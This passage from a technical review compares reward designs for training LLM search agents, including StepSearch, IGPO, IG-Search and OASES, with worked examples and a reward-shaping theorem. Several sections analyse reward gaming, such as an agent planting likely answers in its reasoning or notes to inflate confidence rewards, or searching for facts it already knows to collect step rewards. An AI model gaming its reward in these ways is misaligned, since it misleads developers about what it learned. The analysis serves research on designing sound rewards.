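to the chance of success. With s at 0.7, that is about 0.06, because the agent has usually found the answer already. With s at 0.2 it is about 0.13, and with s at 0 it is nothing. Real searches are not independent, as the repeated Rolling Stones passage shows, but the pattern is the same: no searching with a useless engine, a lot with a weak one and less with a good one. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found a similar trade-off between training methods, where agents that wrote weaker queries made up for it with more searches.

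An outcome-only reward does little to discourage searches that make no difference, so the quick decline in searching with random passages suggests that searching lowered the score. Perhaps irrelevant passages misled the model, or searches used up its limited number of actions. The agent's final score of 24.1% is close to the 27.6% that the same base model reached in the Search-R1 experiments when trained without a search engine.

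These four runs are better evidence of instrumental gathering than the rising curves in Search-R1, because they used the same model, training questions and algorithm and differed only in how useful searching was. If the instructions alone had caused the agents to search, or if PPO tended to increase the number of searches whether or not they helped, the agent given random passages should have kept searching too.

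A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues trained the 3B base model on sets of 1 to 10,000 questions. With a single question, the model earned high rewards in training but did not learn to search, while with 100 or more it learned to search stably. They attribute the high rewards on small sets to overfitting. A model that sees one question repeatedly can memorise the answer, which makes searching useless even with a good search engine.

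### Learning to search and continuing to search

The engine experiment shows what agents learn, but not what they do after searching stops being useful, because each agent trained with its own engine from the start. The agent with exact E5 may have learned to judge when a search would help, or it may have learned a search routine that happened to suit its engine. Either would produce the same results, and only a test that gave the trained agent random passages would distinguish the two explanations.

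Jin and colleagues gave trained agents new search engines, but only ones that worked. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0% with BM25 and 42.4% with exact E5, the same as the agent trained with exact E5. They report accuracy for this test but not the number of searches, so the BM25 agent may have searched less once it had a better engine, or it may have searched just as often and got better passages. They also left the agent trained with random passages out of this test, so we don't know whether it would have started searching again with a good engine.

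Even during training, agents don't always search when it is useful. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), the searcher in one system learned only from the final answer. The share of attempts without a search rose from 0.5% to 100% within 100 training steps, while exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

### A model that rarely began to search

An agent can also fail to learn to search because it rarely searches in the first place. Jin and colleagues compared the 7B base model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size specialised for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model rarely searched early in training, so the reward had few successful searches to reinforce. With PPO it learned slowly and reached 34.4%, compared with 43.4% for the base model. With GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 10.0%, compared with 42.0%.

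Jin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model had more trouble learning the search format because it was worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Missing searches alone don't explain how low the GRPO score is. The general model trained with random passages had stopped searching and still scored 24.1%, so the collapse probably damaged the reasoning model's ability to answer as well.

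The problem was less severe in larger models. Jin and colleagues found that at 14B, both the reasoning model and the general model learned to search. With PPO, the reasoning model scored 43.2% and the general model 45.9%, although with GRPO the gap was still wide, at 32.1% and 49.1%. The 7B reasoning model had a format reward of 0.2 throughout, but it could earn that without searching.

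## StepSearch, which pays for finding the right documents

StepSearch rewards each search round separately, and it also credits the passages that an agent needs along the way, such as the one naming Britney Spears in the perfume question. The retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested applied to a whole rollout and counted only passages containing the final answer. Zheng, An and colleagues (2025) presented StepSearch in a paper of the same name at the language-processing conference EMNLP. They built it on Search-R1's code and trained it with PPO, so the main new parts are the rewards and the data needed to compute them.

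### Sub-questions and reference queries

Scoring a single search requires knowing what the agent should have been looking for. MuSiQue's sub-questions and supporting paragraphs provide much of this. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the sub-questions into a more coherent series with answers, and to write several search queries for each step. They sent each query to several sources, such as Google, Bing and a copy of Wikipedia, and kept the query if at least half the sources returned valid results. This produced about 60,000 reference queries. The training set has about 19,000 questions.

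The choice of GPT-4o seems to matter little. With three passages per query, GPT-4o's queries retrieved 73.0% of the relevant documents, and those of the open model Qwen2.5-72B retrieved 72.8%. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results, raised both figures to about 86.5%. Zheng and colleagues trained without a reranker, so even good queries would miss about a quarter of the documents, and an agent can write a sensible query but receive little reward for it.

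### Rewards for the answer and the wording of queries

The answer reward is the F1 score of the final answer, or 0 if the rollout breaks the format rules. The rules require at least one round of reasoning and searching, so an agent that answers correctly from memory scores 0.

The search-key reward compares the agent's queries with the reference queries. For each sub-question, the software finds the best match between any query the agent sent and any reference query for that sub-question, then averages these scores:

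$$r_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{j,\,t}\ F_1(q_t,\,k_{ij})$$

Here M is the number of sub-questions, $q_t$ is the agent's query in round t, and $k_{ij}$ is the j-th reference query for sub-question i. The software multiplies this score by a fixed weight and adds it to the answer reward.

In one printed rollout, the agent had to find the county and state of the city where radio station KBQI is located. It searched for "where is KBQI located" and then "Albuquerque county and state". If the reference queries were "KBQI location" and "Albuquerque county", the best matches would score 0.33 and 0.67, which average to a search-key score of 0.5. The first query loses credit for using "located" instead of "location", although this would make little difference to most search engines.

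The search-key reward has two further weaknesses. Sending more queries can never lower it, because it uses the best match. It also depends on a query's words, not on what the query retrieves. When Zheng and colleagues used it as the only reward for searching, training was more likely to collapse. In a rollout from such a run, the agent wrote a query about Otto von Bismarck's birth with a broken closing marker, so no search took place. The agent then made up a passage and answered "1 April 1815". That is Bismarck's real date of birth, but the dataset's reference answer is "1862".

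### A reward for each search round

The step reward depends on how similar the retrieved passages are to the question's gold documents. The software measures this with TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a document and rare in the whole collection. Similarity ranges from 0 for documents with no words in common to 1 for identical documents.

Let $c_i^t$ be the highest similarity between gold document i and any passage retrieved in round t. Let $m_i^{t-1}$ be the highest similarity from all earlier rounds, starting at 0. With n gold documents, the information gain of round t is

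$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(c_i^t - m_i^{t-1},\ 0\big)$$

A search therefore receives a positive reward only if it gets closer to a gold document than any earlier search did. The redundancy penalty $P_t$ is the share of the round's passages that the agent had already retrieved, and the step reward is $G_t - P_t$.

As an invented example, take a question with two gold documents, A and B, and a search engine that returns three passages each time:

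| Round | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Gain | Repeated passages | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 of 3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1 of 3 | −0.03 |
| 3 | No improvement | No improvement | 0 | 3 of 3 | −1 |

In round 2, the best similarity to B rises by 0.6, an average gain of 0.30 over the two documents. The lower similarity to A doesn't matter, because the agent keeps its best result from round 1. But one repeated passage brings a penalty of 0.33, so this useful search gets a slightly negative reward. Round 3 finds nothing new and gets the full penalty.

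The software places each step reward at the last token of its search round, and the answer and search-key rewards at the last token of the rollout. A token's advantage depends on the rewards at or after it, so the third query gets no credit for documents found earlier. However, its penalty can also lower the advantage of the first two queries. This placement addresses the credit problem that *InfoAgent* reports with its whole-rollout bonus.

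### Why the gains add up to coverage

The gain for a gold document in any round is exactly the increase in its best similarity so far, $m_i^t - m_i^{t-1}$. When the gains are added up over T rounds, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_i^T - m_i^0\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^T$$

The result is the agent's final coverage, which is the closest match it retrieved for each gold document, averaged over those documents. In the example this is (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65, which equals 0.35 + 0.30 + 0. The total would be the same whether the agent found those passages in one search or five. It can never exceed 1, so the agent cannot increase it just by searching more often.

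Over the three rounds, the gains total 0.65 and the redundancy penalties total 1.33, so the step rewards add up to −0.68. The penalty for one completely redundant search is as large as the total gain from perfect coverage of all the gold documents.

The penalty also matters more for longer questions. A new gold document adds at most 1/n to coverage, while each repeated passage subtracts 1/3. On a four-hop question, a search that finds one new gold document and one repeated passage scores at most 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. Such a search is worthwhile only if it improves the answer enough or leads to other rewards later.

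A rollout from early in training shows the behaviour the penalty targets. The agent had to identify the institution that publishes a journal named after the state where Eastwood Park Historic District is located. Its first search showed that the district is in Minot, North Dakota, but it then searched for the district's location anyway. Judging by their titles, two of the three passages were repeats, which would make the penalty 0.67. Zheng and colleagues think the agent searched again to confirm the correct document because it didn't trust it. They argue that repeated confirmation wastes searches and makes hallucinations worse, whereas Jin and colleagues interpreted the extra query about McComb more favourably, as self-verification.

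However, the penalty applies only to repeated passages. An agent that keeps retrieving new but irrelevant passages gets a step reward of about 0, so training discourages such searches only if they hurt the answer or use up the search limit.

### Rewarding searches for known answers

The step reward doesn't depend on what the agent already knows. Suppose an agent knows the answer to a question and always gives it. Leaving out the search-key reward, the agent earns 0 if it doesn't search, because of the format rule. It earns 1.35 with one search like round 1 in the example, and 1.65 if a second search raises coverage to 0.65 without repeats. Under Search-R1's reward, it would earn 1 in all three cases.

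A StepSearch agent that looks up something it already knows may be doing what training rewarded, so the search is poor evidence that the agent searches because information helps it answer. The agent keeps the reward for coverage at the end of the rollout, so that reward can also change which behaviour is best. A theorem on reward shaping makes this problem precise.

Zheng and colleagues ask whether an agent needs to search for every question, but the agent in their example gave a wrong answer that another search might have corrected. The agent had to name a child of the Serbian ruler Stefan Nemanja. It found nothing relevant and answered from memory with Stefan Uroš II Milutin, who was Nemanja's great-grandson. Zheng and colleagues accept this answer and blame the mismatch on the reference answer, Saint Sava, who was Nemanja's son.

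An agent can also find the right document and fail to use it. Another question required the agent to name the father of Empress Wang's husband. The first search returned passages about three women called Empress Wang, which included everything the agent needed to reach the correct answer, Yang Xingmi. But the agent followed the first passage, which was about a different empress, and answered wrongly. If the relevant passages were the gold documents, that search would have earned close to the maximum gain even though the agent ignored them. Zheng and colleagues report that their agent tends to rely too heavily on the first result.

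### Results on four sets of questions

Zheng and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. The table shows exact match, in percent, for agents trained from the base models, with unweighted averages over the four multi-hop sets. Plain PPO is PPO rewarded only for the answer's F1 score.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
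| 3B, plain PPO | 22.3 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| 3B, Search-R1 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 32.9 | 33.9 | 18.1 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| 7B, plain PPO | 37.4 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 32.2 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 43.2 | 35.0 | 20.6 | 43.0 | 35.5 |
| 7B, StepSearch | 38.0 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 46.7 | 36.2 |

The 3B agent improved greatly on every set. Its average is more than 11 points above plain PPO's, a gap far larger than the variation between repeated runs of Search-R1.

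The evidence at 7B is much weaker. StepSearch gained 10.3 points over plain PPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 0.6 on HotpotQA, 1.8 on MuSiQue and 3.5 (about four questions) on Bamboogle. Even with MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions, the difference between two independent agents at this level of accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, before allowing for variation between training runs, so the gain there could be noise. Most of the average gain comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are fairly formulaic.

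StepSearch claims in its abstract to beat other search agents trained by reinforcement learning by 11.2 points at 3B and 4.2 points at 7B. Those figures are close to its average gains over plain PPO. Its average gain over Search-R1, the strongest 7B competitor in the table, is less than one point, and Search-R1 scores 5.2 points higher on HotpotQA.

The 3B StepSearch agent also beat Search-R1 when using a search engine it had not used in training. When Zheng and colleagues switched to an online search service, it averaged 36.9%, compared with 28.2% for Search-R1. At 7B, Search-R1 was slightly ahead, with 45.9% against 44.6%, so StepSearch again showed no clear benefit for the larger model.

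### Which rewards made the difference

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with only some of the rewards, adding individual rewards to the answer reward at 3B and removing individual rewards from the full system at 7B. Only the 7B agents had the search-key reward. The table gives average exact match over the same four sets.

| Step reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 32.4 |
| Redundancy penalty only | 19.0 | 34.0 |
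| Information gain only | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Both | 30.0 | 36.2 |

With the 3B model, the information-gain reward accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the penalty added nothing noticeable. With the 7B model, the information-gain reward helped only when combined with the penalty. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty cannot teach good searching by itself but makes the information-gain reward more effective, which fits the 7B results. Perhaps the larger model already found most of the documents and mainly needed to stop repeating searches. This explanation is tentative because the differences are a few points and may come from single training runs.

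On MuSiQue, the 7B agent scored 21.6% with all the rewards and 19.2% without the step rewards. Leaving out the search-key reward made little difference, lowering the 7B average from 36.2% to 35.7% and raising the HotpotQA score from 38.0% to 40.4%. At 3B, adding only the search-key reward to the answer reward gave an average of 19.9%, about two points above plain PPO.

A different intermediate reward did nearly as well as information gain at 3B. Zheng and colleagues had the agent answer each sub-question and rewarded those answers at the end of the rollout. The agent averaged 28.0% without any reward for the documents it retrieved. However, the prompt also told the agent to break the question into sub-questions, which may account for part of the improvement.

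Jin and colleagues' format experiment suggests another explanation for the large gain at 3B. With a reward for correct format and none for retrieval, the same 3B base model reached about 31% on these four sets, slightly more than with StepSearch. Rewarding information gain may help a small model partly by teaching it the format, because only a well-formed query retrieves anything, so each gain also rewards the correct use of search markers.

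### Fewer searches at 7B

Zheng and colleagues counted searches on MuSiQue's validation questions, using the collection of documents they had built from the dataset. An effective search is one that they counted as making progress towards the target documents. These agents all started from the 7B base model:

| Agent | Searches | Effective searches (%) | Target documents found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
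| ZeroSearch | 3,242 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| ReSearch | 7,538 | 37.9 | 73.7 |
| Search-R1 | 7,585 | 45.3 | 81.4 |
| StepSearch | 5,870 | 67.8 | 85.5 |

StepSearch made 23% fewer searches than Search-R1 and still found slightly more of the documents. At 3B, it searched 6% more often than Search-R1 and found 83.3% of the documents, compared with Search-R1's 63.9%. Rewarding retrieval did not lead to excessive searching, which is what one would expect when the reward favors coverage and penalizes repeats.

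The test favours StepSearch, which had trained on MuSiQue questions with the same kind of document collection, whereas Search-R1 had not. ReSearch is a fairer comparison in this respect because it also trained on MuSiQue. ReSearch still searched more and found less than StepSearch, although its training algorithm and prompt were different.

If the test used all 2,417 questions, StepSearch averaged about 2.4 searches per question. The questions average 2.65 hops. The agent may stop once it has enough information, or it may have learned a routine of roughly one search per hop. The totals don't distinguish the two, and the test contains no questions chosen because the agent already knew the answer.

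### Differences other than the reward

StepSearch and Search-R1 also differ in their training data. Search-R1 trained on about 170,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and StepSearch on 19,000 from MuSiQue. Each 7B agent did better on the multi-hop set it had trained on. StepSearch's results are in one way more impressive because it used less data, but its multi-hop questions may also be more useful for learning to search than a larger set with many single-hop ones. In the preprint of *StepSearch*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they didn't know how the method would perform with as much training data as Search-R1. The published paper leaves this out.

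StepSearch also trained with a document collection about 0.35% the size of Search-R1's. Relevant passages are easier to find in a smaller collection, so a reasonable query is more likely to earn a reward early in training.

StepSearch's prompt also instructs the agent to check whether the results contain the answer and, if they don't, to correct its query and search again. Search-R1's prompt doesn't include these instructions.

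The rule requiring at least one search matters most for interpreting the agent's behaviour. StepSearch applies it throughout training, while R1-Searcher rewarded searching only in its first stage. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a similar rule, which sets the final reward to 0 if the agent answers before recording any facts. This is meant to ensure that correct answers rest on explicit evidence, which makes them easier for users to check. But an agent trained this way has no incentive to learn when it could answer without searching.

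The comparison with plain PPO is better because it comes from the same group and presumably used the same questions, but Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the plain PPO agent had to follow the same rule about searching.

Results for the competing agents also depend on how researchers run them. Between StepSearch's preprint and the published paper, the average for ZeroSearch's 7B instruct agent rose from 25.5% to 35.0%, while StepSearch's results and headline gains stayed the same. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* makes the general point that without a controlled comparison, researchers can't tell whether gains come from better credit assignment or from favourable test conditions.

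### The need for gold documents

StepSearch's step reward requires gold documents for every training question, although the trained agent can search without them. According to the instructions published with the code, these documents must exactly match the ones in the search collection. Supplying them is manageable for questions built from Wikipedia paragraphs, but much harder for open-ended questions on the live web, where pages change and different sets of documents could support the same answer. Zheng and colleagues list the dependence on gold documents among the limitations of their method.

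Gold documents can also make the reward too narrow. If an agent finds the right fact on a page that the dataset doesn't list, the page's TF-IDF score depends only on the words it shares with the gold document. A page with similar vocabulary but without the fact could score higher.

*Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Samarinas, Chang and Zamani, 2026) criticises StepSearch for relying on gold documents and TF-IDF. Its method, SLATE, uses another language model to score each piece of reasoning and each query as −1, 0 or +1. This model needs the correct final answer but no gold documents. SLATE also generates five next steps from the same point in a rollout and compares them, so that differences in score depend on that step alone.

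SLATE also adds a small bonus for answering early. With a limit of four actions, the bonus is 0.05 for answering at the second step and 0.025 for answering at the third. Unlike StepSearch's penalty, the bonus gives the agent a reason to stop even when another search would return new passages.

At 7B, SLATE averaged 40.1% on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 36.2% for StepSearch. But Samarinas and colleagues trained SLATE on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and used StepSearch's published scores without retraining it, so the comparison has the same problem as the one with Search-R1. In a more informative ablation, they replaced the judge's scores with an exact-match reward, and SLATE's average fell to 37.7%. That suggests the judge's scores help, but it doesn't show whether they work better than a reward based on gold documents.

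Document labels are still used where datasets provide them. *SEEDS* (2026) describes an agent that sees previews of search results and chooses which documents to open. On HotpotQA, the agent earns credit the first time it opens each supporting document, even if the document contains only an intermediate fact. It loses reward for opening irrelevant documents, including ones it hasn't seen, which StepSearch's penalty for repeats would not cover.

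## Rewards based on the model's own confidence, and whether they change the goal

StepSearch can score a search only if the dataset lists the documents the agent should find. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own confidence instead, so it needs only the reference answer. After each search, IGPO measures how likely the model is to give that answer and rewards any increase.

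A reward based on the model's own confidence might just help the agent learn to answer questions, or it might give the agent another goal. A 1999 theorem about reward shaping distinguishes these effects fairly precisely, and most of these methods do some of both.

### A reward for rising confidence

To measure confidence, IGPO does not ask the model to write an answer. The software takes the text so far, adds a stock sentence stating that there is now enough information, and puts the reference answer after it. It then reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. For a question q, a reference answer a with L tokens, and a rollout o up to turn t, the confidence is

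$$\log \pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t})=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_j\mid q,o_{\le t},a_{<j})$$

and the reward for turn t is the change since the previous turn:

$$r_t=\log \pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t})-\log \pi(a\mid q,o_{\le t-1})$$

Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from looking less likely just because they are long. But a confidence of 0.4 then usually doesn't mean the model has a 40% chance of writing the answer. If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, the chance of writing all four is under 3%.

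As an invented example, take a question with a one-token answer, so that the two are the same. Confidence starts at 0.1, and the agent searches three times:

| Search | Confidence before | Confidence after | Rise in probability | IGPO reward (rise in log-probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The useless second search earns nothing. The first search earns twice as much as the third, because it multiplied the confidence by four and the third only doubled it. A rise from 0.001 to 0.004 would also earn 1.39, even though the agent would still almost certainly answer wrongly. This helps on hard questions where every rollout in a group fails, because a search that made some progress still earns more than one that made none. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the plain rise in probability, and agents trained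 that way scored less than a point lower on average.

The confidence gains and the F1 score of the final answer are on different scales, so IGPO normalises them separately within each group of 16 rollouts. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised rewards from its own turn onwards, as in *DeepSeekMath*'s process supervision.

Measuring the model's confidence added less than 0.02% to the time of a training step because the software can compute it for every turn in a single pass.

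### What IGPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with live Google search and up to ten turns per question. By the developers' own figures, average F1 over seven question sets was 51.9 with GRPO and 60.2 with IGPO at 7B, and 32.3 with GRPO and 48.9 with IGPO at 3B.

The 3B GRPO baseline looks weak. The earlier Search-R1 3B instruct agent reached an average exact match of 32.5% on the same seven sets, using only an old copy of Wikipedia. F1 is never lower than exact match, so the GRPO agent did no better with Google than Search-R1 did without it. Part of the 16.6-point gain may therefore come from a GRPO run that went badly.

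Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the confidence gains alone, with no reward for the final answer. This table averages their F1 scores by type of question:

| Reward | 3B, single-hop | 3B, multi-hop | 7B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 40.5 | 26.2 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| Confidence gains only | 38.5 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 53.4 | 45.6 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

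The agents that received no reward for their answers did better than GRPO on all four multi-hop sets and worse on all three single-hop sets, at both model sizes. Multi-hop questions depend more on a good series of searches. Single-hop questions depend more on picking out the answer and wording it as the reference does, and only the answer reward trains those skills directly.

An agent trained only on the confidence reward still answered well in these runs, but the average F1 score doesn't measure whether it also searched when it had no need to. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they take these results as evidence that agents can't game the reward.

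An agent could also plausibly game this reward by writing a few likely answers into its reasoning. Because the reasoning is part of each turn, this could raise the probability of the reference answer without the agent finding anything. Wang and colleagues don't report this happening. In one of their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to infer the answer from the agent's reasoning alone, on questions that both 7B agents had answered correctly. It succeeded for 92.0% of IGPO's rollouts and 89.0% of GRPO's. IGPO's agent evidently put slightly more of the relevant information into its reasoning, but the test can't show whether the agent found that information or remembered it.

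The reward fails more clearly when a question has several right answers. One HotpotQA training question was "Who is the author of Childhood?", and several authors have written a book with that title. The agent found one of them, Nathalie Sarraute, but the dataset listed someone else. The agent's confidence in the listed answer fell by more than half, which produced a reward of −0.81. An outcome-only reward would also have marked her name as wrong, but IGPO penalized the search as well. Wang and colleagues found that IGPO scored below GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and they consider ambiguous training questions the main cause.

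### Comparing real documents with random ones

IGPO's reward covers everything in a turn, including the reasoning, the query and the passages. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the query's contribution. They replace the passages from one search, and the agent's notes on them, with passages and notes from other questions in the same training batch. The reward is the log-confidence with the real material minus the average log-confidence with several random replacements.

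Random passages are a fairer baseline than no passages because they keep the two texts similar in length and structure. When Liang and colleagues used an empty context instead, the agent did worse, mostly on multi-hop questions.

In the three-search example, suppose random passages would have left confidence where it was before each search. IG-Search would then give the same rewards as IGPO. But random passages can also distract the model, and the agent's own reasoning can raise confidence before any passage arrives. With invented numbers for both effects, the results differ:

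| Search | Confidence with real passages | Confidence with random passages | IG-Search, raw | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

IG-Search rewards the second search even though it found nothing useful, because random passages would have lowered the agent's confidence. This is a flaw. Before the third search, the agent worked out part of the answer from what it had already read, which would have raised its confidence to 0.6 whatever passages came back. IG-Search credits the third search only with any increase beyond that, which is an advantage over IGPO.

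The notes are another weak point. The software replaces them together with the passages, so an agent can make an unhelpful search look informative by writing a remembered answer into its notes. Huang and colleagues' query credit did not have this problem because it depended only on the retrieved passages.

Liang and colleagues add the result only to the advantage of the query's own tokens. Because they don't subtract a group average from it, a good query gets credit even when every rollout in the group gets the answer wrong. With a 3B model, IG-Search averaged 43.0% exact match, 0.9 points above the best step-level competitor and 1.6 points above the best method that scored whole rollouts. Both differences are smaller than the gap between two runs of the same Search-R1 experiment. Training took about 6.4% longer.

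### Answering the question after every search

The probability that a model gives to an answer it is shown may not match what it would write by itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, therefore have the model write an actual answer at each stage, once from the question alone and once after every search. The software scores each answer against the reference in the same way as the final one. If $g_t$ is the score after search t, that search earns

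$$r_t=\alpha\,(g_t-g_{t-1})$$

where α sets how much the step rewards count. The final answer earns its own score as usual.

This measures what the developers care about more directly, but each measurement is noisier. Suppose the confidences in the example are the model's chances of writing the correct answer, and the score is exact match. The four answers might score 0, 1, 0 and 1, so with α at 1 the three searches would earn +1, −1 and +1. The second search left the model's chance of being right at 40%, but it loses a point because the model happened to be right before it and wrong after it. At that chance, the two scores differ 48% of the time. These errors average out over many rollouts. The method also needs more computation, since a rollout with three searches requires four additional answers.

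In OASES, Zhang and colleagues train one model both to search and to give the intermediate answers. They worry that a frozen evaluator would become unreliable as the agent's way of searching changed. They report that OASES beat other reinforcement-learning methods on five multi-hop question sets, and that training both roles worked better than freezing the evaluator.

A useful side effect of training the model to answer from the question alone is that no search can raise the score once the model knows the answer, because $g_0$ is already 1. StepSearch, in contrast, would keep rewarding the model for looking up the documents.

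### When an extra reward leaves the goal unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) shows when developers can add a reward without changing which behaviour is best. It covers any agent that moves between states and earns rewards on the way. For a search agent, the state is all the text so far, including the retrieved passages.

Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such as the agent's confidence in the reference answer. Then give the agent this additional reward for moving from state $s_{t-1}$ to state $s_t$:

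$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and it is usually 1 for search agents. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. The theorem is that this additional reward leaves the best policy unchanged if Φ is zero once the attempt is over. Φ doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, though a poor choice may slow learning.

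The reason is the same kind of cancellation that turned StepSearch's gains into coverage. Over an attempt with T steps, including the step of writing the answer, the additional rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That term depends only on the question, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and can't change their ranking.

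In the example, let Φ be the agent's confidence. The three searches earn 0.3, 0 and 0.4. Writing the answer takes Φ from 0.8 to zero, so that step earns −0.8, which cancels the 0.7 earned by searching and leaves a total of −0.1. An agent that answered without searching would also get −0.1.

This changes the credit that each token receives. Suppose the answer is right and scores 1. Adding up the rewards from each point onwards gives the first query 0.9, the second and third queries 0.6 each, and the answer 0.2. Each figure is the final score minus the agent's confidence at that point. PPO makes the same calculation with its value model, so repaid confidence makes learning easier by giving GRPO a rough substitute for the value model it lacks, without adding a goal.

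Without the repayment, the total is 0.7, the final confidence minus the initial confidence. An agent can increase this total by ending with higher confidence, whether or not its answer improves.

A search agent's state contains its whole history, so the total of the step rewards received so far is a function of the state, and each step reward is the change in that function. With γ at 1, any step-level reward therefore has the form that the theorem requires, including one that gives a point for every search. Subtracting the accumulated total at the end is what makes a reward safe.

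### Which conditions each method breaks

The theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed while the developers compare policies, and that the agent receives the rewards as defined, without rescaling that depends on other rollouts. The methods depart from these conditions in different ways:

| Method | What the agent keeps at the end | Step rewards normalised within groups | Score changes as the model trains |
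|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | Coverage of gold documents, minus penalties | No | No |
| IGPO | Log-confidence in the reference answer | Yes | Yes |
| IG-Search | The bonuses for its queries | No | Yes |
| OASES | Score of an answer written after the last search | No | Yes |

StepSearch computes its step rewards from fixed documents and trains with PPO, so the only problem is that the agent keeps those rewards when it answers. For the question whose answer the agent already knew, it received a total reward of 1.35 with one search and 1.65 with two. If the software subtracted the final coverage when the agent answered, both totals would be 1, and the second search would no longer increase the reward. The format rule would still require one search.

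IGPO breaks all three conditions. The agent is still rewarded for the log-confidence it has in the right answer after its last search. This adds a second goal, but a closely related one, since an agent that is more confident in the right answer usually gives that answer.

Normalisation has a less obvious effect. Suppose a rollout makes n searches with a total gain of G, and the group's gains have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The normalised gains add up to

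$$\frac{G-n\mu}{\sigma}$$

so the total now depends on the number of searches. Take a group of two rollouts for simplicity. One is the example, with gains of 1.39, 0 and 0.69. The other gets from 0.1 to 0.8 in a single search, for a gain of 2.08. Both have the same total gain, but μ is 1.04 and σ is 0.77, so the normalised totals are −1.34 for the rollout with three searches and +1.34 for the rollout with one. In effect, IGPO charges for each search when searches usually help.

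When searches usually lower confidence, as with an ambiguous question, μ is negative. Subtracting it raises every search's reward, so a search that changes nothing earns a positive one. Dividing by σ also magnifies very small differences. If the agent already knows an answer and its confidence moves only between 0.97 and 0.99, normalisation turns those movements into rewards of ordinary size. Normalising the final scores doesn't add or subtract reward for each extra search, because each rollout has exactly one final score however often it searches.

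The theorem also assumes a fixed score, but IGPO measures confidence with the model being trained. The software scores each rollout with one version of the model, so the intermediate values would still cancel if IGPO subtracted the final value from the agent's reward. It doesn't, so the agent's goal shifts slightly as the model changes.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) avoids the shift by measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. Its agent opens documents from a fixed collection instead of writing queries, which makes the task easier. In one small experiment with a 3B model, CIGPO reached an F1 of 0.518 on HotpotQA, against 0.430 for the best GRPO checkpoint. GRPO then collapsed into badly formatted output. It had only two rollouts per group, so equal scores were unusually likely, and once both rollouts were badly formatted, it had nothing to learn from.

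Dou's figures also indicate roughly how far confidence and correctness can diverge. The total gain averaged 4.06 in rollouts with correct answers and 2.10 in rollouts with wrong ones. An agent that keeps this reward therefore receives, on average, about half as much for gathering information when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly.

OASES breaks the conditions in the least harmful way. Its step rewards add up to α($g_T - g_0$), where $g_T$ is the score of the answer written after the last search. The final answer comes from nearly the same text and should score about the same. If the two expected scores were equal, the agent's total reward would be (1 + α) times that score minus α$g_0$, which depends only on the question, so the step rewards would only make correct answers count for more. The scores still differ somewhat because the final answer follows more reasoning and a different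 prompt, and because the model is also learning to write the intermediate answers.

### What an agent gains by searching for something it knows

The methods therefore range from OASES, whose step rewards mostly speed up learning, to StepSearch, whose step rewards add a goal. IGPO lies between them. It usually gives little reward for checking a known answer, but normalisation can make that reward much larger or turn it into a penalty.

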